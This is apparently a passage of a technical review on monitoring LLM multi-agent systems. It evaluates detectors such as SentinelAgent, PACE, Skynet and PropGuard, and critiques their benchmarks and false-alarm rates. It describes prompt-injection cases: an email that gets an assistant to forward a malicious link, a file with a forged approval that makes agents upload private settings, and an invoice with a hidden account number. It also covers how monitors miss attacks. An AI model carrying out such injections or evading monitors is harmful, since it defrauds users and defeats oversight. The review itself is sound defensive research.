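SentinelAgent, by He and colleagues, is designed for multi-agent systems and relies on both language models and security staff to define what is abnormal. Before a run, it draws a static graph from the configuration, showing which agents may contact each other and which tools they can use. During the run, it builds a second graph of the actual messages and tool calls.

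SentinelAgent examines the observed graph at three levels. A safety model checks each node for attempts to override an agent's rules and for invented tool calls. Another model checks the messages on each edge for injected instructions. It also compares whole paths with a library of attack paths. A language model drafts this library from the agents' roles and permissions, and security experts revise it.

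If a path matches, SentinelAgent repeats the node and edge checks with a stricter setting. If these checks find nothing wrong, it passes the case to a person. He et al. considered treating every unexpected path as an attack but decided this would cause too many false alarms.

In their first case study, He and colleagues examine an email assistant with a classifier, a summariser and a responder. One email gets the responder to forward a malicious link to another person, and a second gets it to reveal the user's schedule. Both attacks follow paths that ordinary replies also take, so checking the path alone can't detect them. He and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the node and edge checks, but they also list the step from classifier to responder as a deviation, even though ordinary automatic replies include it.

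The second case study uses Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. A user asks the team to open a text file, which contains a claim that its contents can be seen only by running it as a program. The file also appears to contain a forged conversation in which the user approves this. The agents run the script, which uploads a private settings file to an outside server. SentinelAgent traces the chain from the vague request to the upload.

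He and colleagues both listed the attack paths and synthesised the attacks, so the case studies show only that SentinelAgent can recognise attacks its designers anticipated. The paper reports no detection rate or false positive rate. He and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the quality of the policies and that the language models doing the checks can be fooled.

In the invoice assistant, the static graph allows every message and tool call in the attack. SentinelAgent's best chance of detecting the attack would be to find the hidden text when it checks the edges. If the invoice instead openly listed a false account number, there would be no injected instruction to find, and an expert would have to add the invoice rule by hand.

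### What rules cost

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of trade-offs, having tested AuthGraph and several other defences on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before reading outside data and restricts how data may flow through it. Progent writes permissions for each tool, and DRIFT makes a plan but lets a model approve changes to it. SecAlign is a separate model trained to prefer the user's instructions to injected ones, and it uses no rules. The other rows use GPT-4o.

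| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 2% | 76% | 2% | 7% |
| DRIFT | 2% | 70% | 1% | 30% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |
| SecAlign | 2% | 76% | 9% | 55% |

No attack succeeds against CaMeL on AgentDyn, but it also completes none of the tasks. Progent looks almost as good as AuthGraph on AgentDojo but fails nearly all the tasks that need replanning. IPIGuard isn't in the table, but it would probably also struggle when a task requires an unplanned payment or other unplanned change.

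AuthGraph's result is much better, with some qualifications. Its designers ran the comparison themselves, and they left out two of 60 AgentDyn samples. In both, the user had told the agent to rely on a document that the attacker had altered. The designers argue that the user accepted the risk in those cases, but a company would still bear the loss. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, AuthGraph also lowered task completion on AgentDyn from 50% to 37%.

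How often a rule blocks legitimate work depends on whether it describes how agents make a payment or what must be true of the payment. If the payment agent begins to call a currency converter for foreign suppliers, TraceAegis would flag the new sequence of tools, and its rules, which are mined from past behavior, would need updating. The invoice rule would still pass these payments because the account number still comes from the vendor record.

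*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the newest system of this kind, checks both data flow and permission just before each tool call. It first uses a graph to determine whether secret or untrusted data could reach an unsafe action and, if so, which links to cut. It then checks whether the user's request authorises the action's specific effects, within limits such as a budget and an expiry date. Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. It reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most three percentage points.

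When the researchers removed components of PACE across 1,167 paired cases, they found that most of the security gain came from the permission check rather than the graph check. In the tested version, a call that the graph check blocks can still go ahead if the permission check approves it. Their mathematical guarantee for blocked paths applies to a stricter version that they didn't test. The researchers also searched for attacks tailored to PACE, and none succeeded on any of the 30 targets, though with so few targets the true success rate could be as high as about 10%.

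In the invoice case, a user who asks the assistant to pay an invoice has authorised a payment to the vendor but hasn't specified an account number. So besides the user's permission, the check needs a rule for where the account number must come from and a record of where it actually came from.

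## What the published detection rates show

In its main test, Skynet flagged 722 of 808 anomalous workflows and 5 of 562 benign ones. But the benign and anomalous workflows came from different datasets, so the result shows only that Skynet can distinguish those datasets. A company would use it to distinguish bad runs from good runs of the same system, which this test didn't measure.

### Where the test runs came from

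Zhang and colleagues took all their benign runs from Song and colleagues' ETO collection of expert runs. They used 4,494 for training, 562 for validation and 562 for testing. The anomalous runs came from three other public benchmarks.

| Dataset | Contents | Runs in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | Expert runs in ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (school experiments) and WebShop (shopping) | 562 benign |
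| Agent-SafetyBench | Runs in which testers tried to make agents behave unsafely | 111 anomalous |
| AgentErrorBench | Failures without an attacker, in ALFWorld, WebShop and GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 200 anomalous |
| ATBench | Synthetic runs with attacks, bad information or the agent's own mistakes | 497 anomalous |

ATBench supplies more than 60% of the anomalies, and the detectors differ most on it. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built it by having a planner draft scenarios, each from a type of risk and a set of tools. Language models then wrote everything in the runs, including the user's requests, the tool calls and the tools' replies, so no real tool is involved. The runs average nine turns and together call 1,954 different tools. In some runs, an early episode creates something harmless, such as a group identifier, which becomes dangerous only when a later request uses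 it. Five reviewers checked all the runs and changed the safe-or-unsafe label on only five runs.

The full benchmark has 1,000 runs, 497 unsafe and 503 safe. Many come in pairs that share a scenario. In the unsafe version the agent falls for the attack or makes the mistake, and in the safe version it handles the risk properly or the risk is absent. Zhang and colleagues report results only for the unsafe runs.

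### Skynet and six other detectors

The table gives each detector's recall on the three benchmarks. A detector's false positive rate is the same on all three because they use the same 562 benign runs.

| Detector | Agent-SafetyBench | AgentErrorBench | ATBench | Combined | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | 100% | 100% | 82.70% | 89.36% | 0.89% |
| F-GAE | 99.10% | 98.50% | 84.31% | 86.92% | 2.14% |
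| TraceAegis | 96.40% | 94.50% | 34.61% | 58.42% | 3.38% |
| GUARDIAN | 100% | 100% | 18.31% | 49.75% | 0.18% |
| CoLA | 100% | 7.00% | 50.30% | 46.41% | 5.87% |
| TopoGCL | 98.20% | 86.00% | 12.88% | 42.70% | 4.80% |
| GuardAgent | 8.11% | 0% | 16.30% | 11.14% | 0.89% |

F-GAE, CoLA and TopoGCL are general methods for finding unusual graphs, and GuardAgent monitors what an agent writes. GUARDIAN did better than Skynet on the first two benchmarks, where it caught every anomaly with a single false alarm, but it missed more than four in five anomalies on ATBench. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the other detectors transfer poorly to a broad mix of threats, while Skynet's learned model of benign work does transfer.

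GUARDIAN and TraceAegis were at a disadvantage. GUARDIAN was designed to compare the answers of several agents in a debate, and TraceAegis needs the inputs and outputs of tool calls. Zhang and colleagues gave every baseline the same workflow graphs and withheld the raw text from the graph-based ones. The table therefore shows how adapted versions performed on a task the original systems weren't designed for.

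F-GAE is Skynet's closest competitor, but its published figures are inconsistent. Its recall on the three benchmarks corresponds to 110, 197 and 419 detected anomalies, a total of 726, which is four more than Skynet detected. The combined recall in the same row corresponds to only about 702. Its false positive rate of 2.14% means 12 false alarms, but its precision of 90.12% on ATBench would require about 46. TraceAegis's row has similar conflicts, while the other five rows are consistent. Skynet probably raises fewer false alarms than F-GAE, but it is unclear whether it detects more anomalies.

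The detectors also used different rules for choosing thresholds. Skynet's threshold was set to keep the false positive rate below 1%, while each baseline's was set to balance false positives against false negatives. Zhang and colleagues therefore plotted ROC curves, and report that Skynet has the highest detection rate when the false positive rate is low.

### Which causes Skynet detects

ATBench labels each unsafe run with the factor that first made it unsafe.

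| Cause | Unsafe runs | Flagged by Skynet | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that secretly does something harmful | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| Direct prompt injection | 39 | 37 | 94.87% |
| Instructions hidden in a tool's description | 52 | 47 | 90.38% |
| Corrupted tool results | 44 | 39 | 88.64% |
| Harmful request from the user | 61 | 52 | 85.25% |
| Unreliable information | 64 | 52 | 81.25% |
| The agent's own failure | 135 | 102 | 75.56% |
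| Indirect prompt injection | 77 | 57 | 74.03% |

Recall is lowest for indirect injection, the attack the invoice assistant faces. Recall for the agents' own failures is also surprisingly low on ATBench, at 76%, given that Skynet detected all 200 anomalies in AgentErrorBench, which are all failures of this type. The gap may arise because the failures differ in kind, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

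### The missing control

ETO's agents do things like put apples in fridges and buy shirts, while ATBench's update medical records, transfer money and manage support tickets. The datasets also differ in their tools and in which models or people chose the actions. Because the test takes its harmless examples from ETO and its harmful ones from ATBench, a detector that flagged anything unlike ETO, harmless or not, could score just as well as one that recognised harm.

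ATBench's 503 safe runs would have provided a control, because the same generator made them with the same pool of tools. Zhang and colleagues' published numbers would be the same whether Skynet flagged few or most of these runs. If it flagged 0.89% of them, the same share as for ETO, it would raise four or five false alarms and classify about 91% of the benchmark correctly. If it flagged 82.7%, the same share as for the unsafe runs, it would raise 416 false alarms and classify about half the benchmark correctly.

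Combining separate datasets has a real advantage. Different groups released the three anomaly benchmarks independently, so nobody could have designed the attacks to suit the detector. In studies like He and colleagues' case studies, the same people wrote both the attack patterns and the attacks. But including benign runs, such as the safe half of ATBench, would not have made the benchmarks any less independent of Skynet.

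Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove some shortcuts. In the graph-based baselines, they kept only categories and structural measurements, and normalised node and edge counts so that a graph's size alone couldn't determine its score. This addresses size but not unfamiliar tools. They describe this preprocessing only for the baselines, and Skynet's structural encoder receives each step's distance from the start and end of the run. In a simple chain of *n* steps, these two distances add up to *n* − 1, so the encoder can recover the run's length unless the software rescales them.

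Some results count against the idea that Skynet merely detects unfamiliar data. It accepted 86 of the ATBench runs, even though their tools should all have been new to it, and its recall varied a good deal by cause. AgentErrorBench also shares two simulators with ETO, so tool names alone can't explain Skynet's perfect score there. But five of the six baselines caught at least 96% of the Agent-SafetyBench runs, despite their very different designs. Zhang and colleagues say that the focused benchmarks contain coarse changes that any graph monitor would detect. Those changes could reflect unsafe behaviour or just a different dataset.

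### Catching hallucinations without reading the text

AgentErrorBench sorts its failures into 17 types. Skynet caught every run of every type, including 13 of 13 labelled as hallucinations and 4 of 4 with a wrong parameter. These samples are small enough that even with 13 of 13 caught, the true recall could be as low as 75%, and five of the types have fewer than five runs each. Still, it's strange that Skynet caught every hallucination when it receives only roles, action types, tools, statuses and connections.

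One innocent explanation is that Skynet could detect a false belief from its effects on the graph, without reading the false claim itself. In a simulator, a false belief soon leads to bad actions. An agent that wrongly believes a mug is in a cupboard opens the cupboard, finds nothing and starts searching elsewhere. The graph gets longer and fills up with failed actions.

The perfect scores could also result from unfamiliarity with the agents, even in the simulators that the datasets share. Skynet was trained on efficient expert runs, so it may flag ordinary language-model agents whether they fail or succeed. This explanation is untested. Testing it would require collecting successful ALFWorld and WebShop runs by the agents that produced the failures and checking how many of them Skynet flags.

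A few published ATBench examples show the limits of the categories more clearly. In one, a user asks an agent to send $150 to a supplier called Acme Vendor Solutions. The agent looks up the supplier, and the record lists Global Payouts Inc. as the account holder. The agent ignores the mismatch and pays. The run contains one lookup and one payment, and both succeed.

If the record in the same run had contained the right name, the agent would have made the same two calls, with the same tools, statuses and data flow. Skynet's encoders would have received exactly the same graph, so Skynet would have to give the correct payment and the misdirected one the same score, and flag either both or neither. ATBench lists this example under corrupted tool results, a category in which Skynet caught 39 of 44 runs.

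In another example, a tool that should only read a vehicle's status also changes the sensitivity of its collision-avoidance system. The only evidence in the published example is the text of the tool's reply, and the logged status is "success". Skynet caught all 25 runs in that category. The full runs may contain other clues, because Li and colleagues shortened their examples for publication.

### Scores on the full ATBench task

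Language models that read the whole text find it hard to separate ATBench's safe runs from its unsafe ones. Papers usually report F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

The table shows results on all 1,000 runs. The last column follows from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every run | 49.7% | 66.4% | 100% |
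| GPT-5.4 | 73.7% | 76.7% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.4% | 74.9% | 18% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 78.4% | 77.7% | 19% |

The GPT-5.4 and Gemini results come from Li and colleagues, who released the benchmark in April 2026. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 in their comparison but beat the trivial method of flagging everything by only about ten points. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), published a month later, describes a small model trained to judge agent runs. The best version of that model had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 and flagged about half as many safe runs.

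Skynet's published F1 of 90.0% on ATBench isn't comparable with the language models' much lower scores, because the models had to distinguish ATBench's unsafe runs from its safe runs, while Skynet had to distinguish the unsafe runs from ETO's runs. If Skynet had 82.7% recall and a false positive rate below 1% on the full benchmark, it would beat every model in the table by a wide margin without reading any of the runs' text. That is possible, but it would be surprising enough to deserve a direct test.

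Later papers report very different scores on ATBench. *StepGuard* reports an F1 of 71.2% for its own guard and 69.8% for GPT-5.4, which is seven points below GPT-5.4's score in the original paper. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.4% for a guard that first picks the relevant safety policy from a list, and 96.8% for GPT-5.4, on a version with 500 safe and 500 unsafe runs. That version or the test procedure must have made the task much easier, because a small Qwen model scored 75.8% there and 25.5% in Li and colleagues' test. Jiang and colleagues mention that their data may differ in size and balance from the original release, but changing a few labels couldn't explain a gap that large. There are also earlier versions of the benchmark, including a 500-run release that accompanied *AgentDoG* (2026). Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when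 the benchmark has the same name.

In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) show how much detection results can depend on whether the training data includes runs from the test dataset. They trained small classifiers on the internal states of a language model as it read each run. When the training data included part of ATBench, their best classifiers reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe runs) of 95.0% on the rest. When they trained only on five other benchmarks, the best result on ATBench fell to 60.4%. Much of what the classifiers had learned evidently applied only to ATBench or to very similar runs. Skynet is trained only on benign runs, so it can't learn the features of unsafe ATBench runs in training, but its output can still be affected by features common to ATBench runs in general.

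### Five false alarms in 562 runs

The same 0.89% false positive rate appears for all four of Skynet's test scenarios and for every cause of failure. The repeated figure is a single measurement based on five false alarms.

To find the exact binomial interval at 95% confidence, let *X* be the number of false alarms in 562 independent benign runs. The lower limit is the true rate at which five or more false alarms would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

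*P(X ≥ 5) = 0.025* at the lower limit, and *P(X ≤ 5) = 0.025* at the upper limit

The lower and upper limits on the false alarm rate are 0.29% and 2.06%. For a company that processes 10,000 benign invoices a month, that is between 29 and 206 false alarms. To keep the upper limit below 1% with 562 test runs, a detector could raise at most one false alarm. GUARDIAN was the only detector in the comparison to do so.

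The interval also accounts only for chance variation in which ETO runs were sampled, not for the uncertainty in applying the result to a new system such as the invoice assistant.

### How many runs involved more than one agent

Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of their test runs involve more than one agent. Each ETO run has one agent, as in training. ATBench's format has three roles (user, agent and environment), and each published example has a single agent. These two datasets make up 1,059 of the 1,370 test runs. Zhang and colleagues don't describe the other 311 as multi-agent either, so the test set could contain no multi-agent runs.

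If so, the test contains no handoffs between a planner and its workers, and the detection rates can't show whether Skynet detects bad ones. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test attackers who imitate the structure of benign runs.

### A fairer test

The easiest improvement would be to run the existing detector, with its threshold unchanged, on ATBench's 503 safe runs. A false positive rate near 1% would remove most of the doubt about how the detector handles unfamiliar data. A high rate would be harder to interpret because many of the safe runs contain an attack that the agent resisted, and a company might well want an alarm when an agent finds a hidden instruction and stops work.

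A full test would need ordinary, attacked and failed runs from one system. *StepGuard*'s data generator offers a model for this. For each unsafe run, it makes two safe ones that match it up to the risky step. In one, the agent refuses to go on, and in the other it notices the risk and finds a safe way to continue. The generator also makes a benign run that uses the same tools for an innocent task, so a guard can't succeed just by flagging certain tools.

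With data of this kind, the test could work as follows:

1. Train the detector on several thousand ordinary runs of the system. ATBench's safe runs wouldn't be enough, since Skynet's 150 clusters would get about three each. But Li and colleagues have already used their generator to make 2,000 extra runs for another experiment, so producing more seems feasible.
2. Keep all versions of a scenario together, in either the training set or the test set, so that the detector can't recognise a scenario it has already seen.
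3. Count false alarms separately for ordinary runs and for runs in which the agent resisted an attack. Use at least 2,000 ordinary runs. Ten false alarms among them would put the upper limit of the interval at about 0.92%.
4. For each matched pair, record whether the unsafe run gets the higher score. Chance is 50%, and a detector gains nothing from recognising the dataset, because both runs come from it.
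5. Run simple competitors on the same data, such as the number of steps and the share of tools that never appeared in training. Add counterfeit graphs like Zhao's to see whether the particular sources matter.
6. Train every version several times, since Skynet's own recall varied between runs.

Jiao and Anderson applied the pairwise measure in step 4 to pairs with identical messages and final actions. The two versions differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called, which lacked some information in the unsafe version. Three guard models did no better than chance on these pairs. To check that their method wasn't just reacting to the edit, Jiao and Anderson made the same change to a tool that the agent never called, which shouldn't affect safety. A test of Skynet could copy this idea by rerouting a data-flow edge that matters in one copy of a run and a harmless one in another.

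The test should also include runs with real delegation. Some suitable data may already exist, because *UniGuard* (2026) lists multi-agent traces with both safe and unsafe examples of each type of failure. For example, it lists 80 safe and 68 unsafe traces for the failure in which agents act without adequate approval.

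## From score to action: thresholds, unfinished runs and finding the faulty step

Skynet had a recall of 89.36% and a false positive rate of 0.89% in its main test. At those rates, a company that runs 100,000 workflows a day, 0.1% of them anomalous, would get about 89 real alarms and 889 false ones a day, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

### Ten false alarms for every real one

Precision depends on the share of runs that are anomalous, *π*, as well as on the recall *R* and the false positive rate *F*:

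*precision = πR / (πR + (1−π)F)*

An alarm multiplies the odds that a run is anomalous by *R/F*, which is about 100 for Skynet. If one run in 1,000 is anomalous, an alarm raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:10.

If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, 978 alarms take about 82 hours, a full day's work for ten people. Skynet's false positive rate has a wide confidence interval, so the true workload could be less than half or more than double that.

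The table shows what would change these numbers. The first row uses Skynet's published rates, and the next three use made-up rates for illustration.

| Situation | Real alarms | False alarms | Anomalies missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet's published rates | 89 | 889 | 11 | 9.1% |
| Lower threshold (95% recall, 3% false positives) | 95 | 2,997 | 5 | 3.1% |
| Higher threshold (70% recall, 0.1% false positives) | 70 | 100 | 30 | 41% |
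| Second check that clears 90% of false alarms and 10% of real ones | 80 | 89 | 20 | 47% |
| Published rates, 1% of runs anomalous | 894 | 881 | 106 | 50% |
| Published rates, 0.01% of runs anomalous | 9 | 890 | 1 | 1.0% |

The lower threshold catches about six more anomalies and raises 2,100 more false alarms, roughly 370 for each extra catch.

A second check helps most when it uses different information. Skynet's encoders receive no text, so a check that reads the text of flagged runs could clear many false alarms while reading only about 1% of all runs. If a language-model review cut false alarms by about 60%, as one did for LumiMAS's false positive rate, 356 would remain here, and precision would be 20% if the review kept every real alarm. A second structural detector would probably help less, because it might well flag the same benign runs.

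The base rate differs between kinds of work. Invoices from vendors that the company has never paid before are probably riskier than routine ones. If 1% of them are malicious, half of the same detector's alarms on them are correct, so it makes sense to review those alarms first.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. If a review costs $5 and one alarm in eleven is real, reviewing alarms pays off when catching an anomaly saves more than about $55 on average. But the company couldn't let the detector cancel runs automatically, because it would cancel ten good runs for every bad one.

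### New tools and agents

Skynet's threshold reflects the tools and agents in its benign training runs. If 5% of benign workflows started using a new currency converter and 40% of those scored above the threshold, false alarms would rise from 889 to about 2,840 a day. Precision would drop to 3%, even though the detector would catch as many attacks as before.

Raising the threshold would quickly reduce the number of alarms, but it would apply to every run, so the detector would also miss more attacks on ordinary invoices. Retraining the encoders and clusters on runs with the converter would address the cause. Setting a separate threshold for those runs instead would take less work.

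Both options need fresh benign runs. With the calibration method of Bates and colleagues, the smallest possible *p*-value from *n* calibration runs is 1/(*n*+1), so a false positive limit of 1% requires at least 99 runs and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999. Skynet's 562 validation runs are too few for the 0.1% limit.

A new version of the underlying model can change normal behaviour as much as a new tool can, since it may plan in fewer steps or retry more often. The company can track the share of runs flagged for each tool and model version. A jump right after a release suggests that benign behaviour has changed, although an attacker could also be exploiting the new tool. Someone should therefore inspect a sample of the flagged runs before adding them to the training data, because otherwise the detector may be trained to treat an attack as normal.

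### Scoring a run before it ends

Skynet can score a run once, when the run has finished, but that is too late to stop a payment made during the run. Zhang and colleagues therefore also describe a second use, in which Skynet rescores the partial graph after every new step.

| What Skynet scores | Mean time | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Finished workflow | 0.081 s | 0.228 s |
| Finished workflow with 30 to 121 nodes | 0.139 s | 0.311 s |
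| Partial run at step 1 | 0.005 s | 0.008 s |
| Partial run at step 10 | 0.030 s | 0.124 s |
| Partial run at step 20 | 0.105 s | 0.573 s |
| Partial run at step 80 | 0.049 s | 0.077 s |

These delays are short next to the seconds or minutes a language model can take to write a reply, but they add up. Interpolating between the published times gives a total of about 0.9 seconds to score a 20-step run after every step, so 100,000 such runs would keep one machine busy for roughly a day.

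However, the published totals and means imply that Zhang and colleagues timed only ten workflows for their figures on finished runs. They also found step 80 faster than step 20, which is odd because the graph is larger by then. They attribute this to amortization, but only the longest runs reach step 80, so the averages may differ because they cover different sets of runs.

Even a fast score can come too late. In the invoice assistant, the attacked run's graph matches the benign one until step 7, the payment. Skynet rescores a run after it observes a new step, so the payment may already have gone through. To prevent this, the platform would have to hold the call, add the proposed step to the graph and wait for the score. A monitor that reads the text could act sooner, because the attacker's number is in the log from step 3.

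### The cost of looking twenty times

Every new score is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor looks at a benign run *m* times, and each look independently has a false alarm probability of *F*, the chance of at least one false alarm is

*1 − (1−F)^m*

If 20 looks were independent, each with a 0.89% false alarm rate, 16% of normal runs would raise a false alarm, or about 16,000 a day. But the looks are correlated, because the graph at step 12 contains the whole graph from step 11. If all 20 looks agreed, the rate would stay at 0.89%. The true rate for a 20-step run could be anywhere between 0.89% and 17.8%, the sum of the 20 rates. Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

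The company can measure the combined effect by calibrating on whole runs. It takes benign runs held out of training, scores each one after every step, and records only the highest score. It then sets the threshold so that 1% of these maximum scores exceed it. This accounts for the correlation without estimating it, but the threshold is higher, so some real anomalies will no longer cross it.

Very short partial runs may also get high scores just because they contain so little. A single threshold for all steps would have to be set high enough to allow for those early scores. Separate thresholds for early and late steps would avoid this, as long as the company checks the false alarm rate for the run as a whole.

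### How early detectors notice

Zhang and colleagues report how fast Skynet computes a score, but not how many steps pass before it catches an anomaly. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this delay, called the early intervention rate. It is the share of detected rogue runs in which the monitor's alert comes within *k* steps of the point where the agent went wrong.

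The early intervention rate covers only the rogue runs a monitor detects, so interpreting it also requires recall. If a monitor detects 60 of 100 rogue runs, 45 of them within *k* steps, its early intervention rate is 75%, but it catches only 45% of all rogue runs in time. Felicia and colleagues found no existing method that combined high recall, few false alarms and timely alerts on 9,429 runs by coding agents.

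In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different team from Skynet's, trained a small language model to decide after every step whether to let the run continue or raise an alarm that names the faulty step and agent. The alarm should identify the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have allowed the run to succeed. Part of the training uses pairs of partial runs, one ending just before the decisive error and the other ending with it. The model should let the first continue and raise an alarm on the second.

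On held-out data, AgentForesight raised an alarm at some point in 2.4% of safe runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These rates include the extra false alarms that come from checking a run repeatedly, which Skynet's 0.89% leaves out. At 100,000 runs a day, 2.4% would still mean about 2,400 false alarms daily.

When AgentForesight detected a fault, the step it named was on average 0.59 steps away from the decisive error, compared with 1.77 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This distance measures how accurately the error was located and gives little indication of how late the alarm came. An alarm at step 9 that correctly identifies step 3 as the error would count as perfect, despite coming six steps late.

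*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the dependency experiments described earlier, tried to predict failure from the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a run. On tau-bench, no method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.70, the paper's minimum for a warning, even with the whole run. On SWE-Gym, a linear model with dependency features reached 0.742 after a quarter of the run. But a more flexible model that used only run size reached 0.794, though this score was calculated slightly differently. Adding dependency features to that model raised its score by only 0.005, which could be chance.

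Measuring progress in quarters also makes early prediction look easier than it is. The number of steps in the first quarter indicates the run's final length, which isn't available to a live monitor. Failed SWE-Gym runs tend to be shorter, so length alone helps to predict failure.

### Tracing the invoice fault back to step 3

An alarm on the whole graph does not show which step is faulty. With live scoring, the search can start from the step where the score first crossed the threshold, but the fault may have begun much earlier.

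To find the origin, an investigator can work backwards along the dependencies and ask at each step whether the input was already wrong. In the attacked invoice run, the search goes like this:

1. Step 7 paid the wrong account. The number came from the planner's instructions in step 5.
2. The planner had copied the number from the summary in step 4.
3. The reader agent had copied it from the invoice that it fetched in step 3.
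4. Step 3 fetched the right invoice, as the planner had asked in step 2, but the text contained the attacker's number.

The fault therefore entered the run at step 3. The search never visits the vendor lookup in step 6, because the payment didn't use its result.

The search is this short because it follows a single value, the account number. If the edges didn't record which values they carried, the investigator would have to consider everything upstream of the payment, steps 1 to 5. Wrong edges, which Zhao warns about, could also mislead the search. For example, a rule that links every payment to the latest database read would lead the investigator to step 6, where the vendor record is correct.

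People can also disagree about which step is at fault. The fetch tool worked properly in step 3, and the reader agent in step 4 was the first agent to make a mistake. Under the definition of a decisive error, even step 1 could be at fault, because a plan that said to take account numbers only from the vendor record might have prevented the loss.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) says labels for individual steps are costly and often ambiguous, partly because finding the decisive step can take expert knowledge. It also mentions OAT, a method that avoids these labels by learning how successful runs normally develop and looking for where a failed run departs from that pattern.

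### PropGuard repairs the source and replays the rest

PropGuard, the system by Yan and colleagues, automates the search and then tries to repair the run. Its graph has one node for each agent in each round of messages. It works in five stages:

1. A small graph network reads the agents' responses and gives each node a risk score.
2. A language model called the inspector starts from the riskiest nodes. It can see the messages, memory and tool results around its current position, and it either adds a neighbouring node to the suspicious group or stops.
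3. PropGuard examines each node in the group. If a node is harmful, it records the type of harm and whether the cause was a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself.
4. It keeps the harmful nodes and the links between them. Any node with no harmful node before it counts as a source.
5. It repairs each source, for example by removing an injected instruction or cleaning a memory entry, and then reruns the steps that depended on it, in their original order.

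Yan and colleagues argue that cutting off suspicious agents, as some earlier defences do, also blocks useful information. The table shows the attack success rate for agents in a chain.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 52.0% | 26.7% | 31.3% | 16.0% |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 40.7% | 16.7% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
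| Prompt injection, mathematics | 24.7% | 23.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| Tool attack | 44.0% | 26.7% | 24.3% | 6.3% |
| Memory attack | 29.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

PropGuard also had the lowest attack success rate in all five tests on a tree of agents. But its inspector needs labelled attacks for training, where it is rewarded for finding the nodes that a simulated attack corrupted. It may therefore do worse on attacks that spread differently from the simulated ones.

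In the invoice assistant, PropGuard should trace the fault to the reader agent and identify a tool result as the cause. Fetching the invoice again wouldn't help, because the hidden line would still be there. PropGuard would have to remove the line and rerun the summary and everything after it. If the first payment had already gone through, the rerun would send a second one to the right account without recovering the first.

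### How often automatic methods find the right step

Researchers usually test fault-finding methods on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed multi-agent runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The 126 runs by teams of agents that software assembled have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from hand-built systems and are harder to diagnose.

CHIEF, an established method, turns the flat log into a hierarchy of causal links, works backwards through it and uses what-if questions to rule out suspected causes. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on. Before reading the log, a language model infers how the agents should have handled the task. It then picks out suspicious steps and labels how each pair is related, for example whether the later step builds on the earlier one, introduces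 a new error or corrects an old one. Finally, it assesses whether fixing a suspicious step would have produced the right answer.

In the invoice run, FALAT should label steps 5 and 7 as building on step 4, which would rule them out as the origin of the error. It might then identify step 4 as the faulty step instead of step 3, because it looks for a bad decision and the decision at step 3 to fetch the invoice was correct.

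*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to build a graph and another to search it. Each inheritance edge carries a note on what a later step took from an earlier one and how that went wrong. The second model shifts the blame to the earlier step only if it can confirm the note in the original log.

The table shows how often each method identified the exact faulty step. The one-prompt baseline gives a model the whole log and asks it which step was faulty.

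| Method | Language model | 126 automatically assembled runs | 58 hand-built runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| CHIEF, as its designers reported | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF, rerun by Rafi and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.0% | 10.3% |
| FALAT | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% |
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| Adaptive influence graph | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.2% | 24.1% |
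| Adaptive influence graph | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

(Claude Opus 5 declined one of the 126 runs, so its figures there cover 125.)

Even the best result on the hand-built runs is below 30%. CHIEF's score on those runs fell from 29.3% to 10.3% when another team ran it with the same language model, a larger difference than most of the gaps between methods. The influence graph was correct on 11 more runs out of 125 than a single prompt with Claude Opus 5.

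Some of the improvement has little to do with dependencies. With Claude Sonnet 4, Bakish and colleagues raised the number of correct answers from 26 to 61 out of 126 only by grouping consecutive steps by the same agent. The full graph system reached 68. When Rafi and colleagues removed the dependency labels from FALAT, accuracy on the 126 runs fell by 4.7 percentage points. Removing the layered summaries of the log lowered accuracy by 10.3 points.

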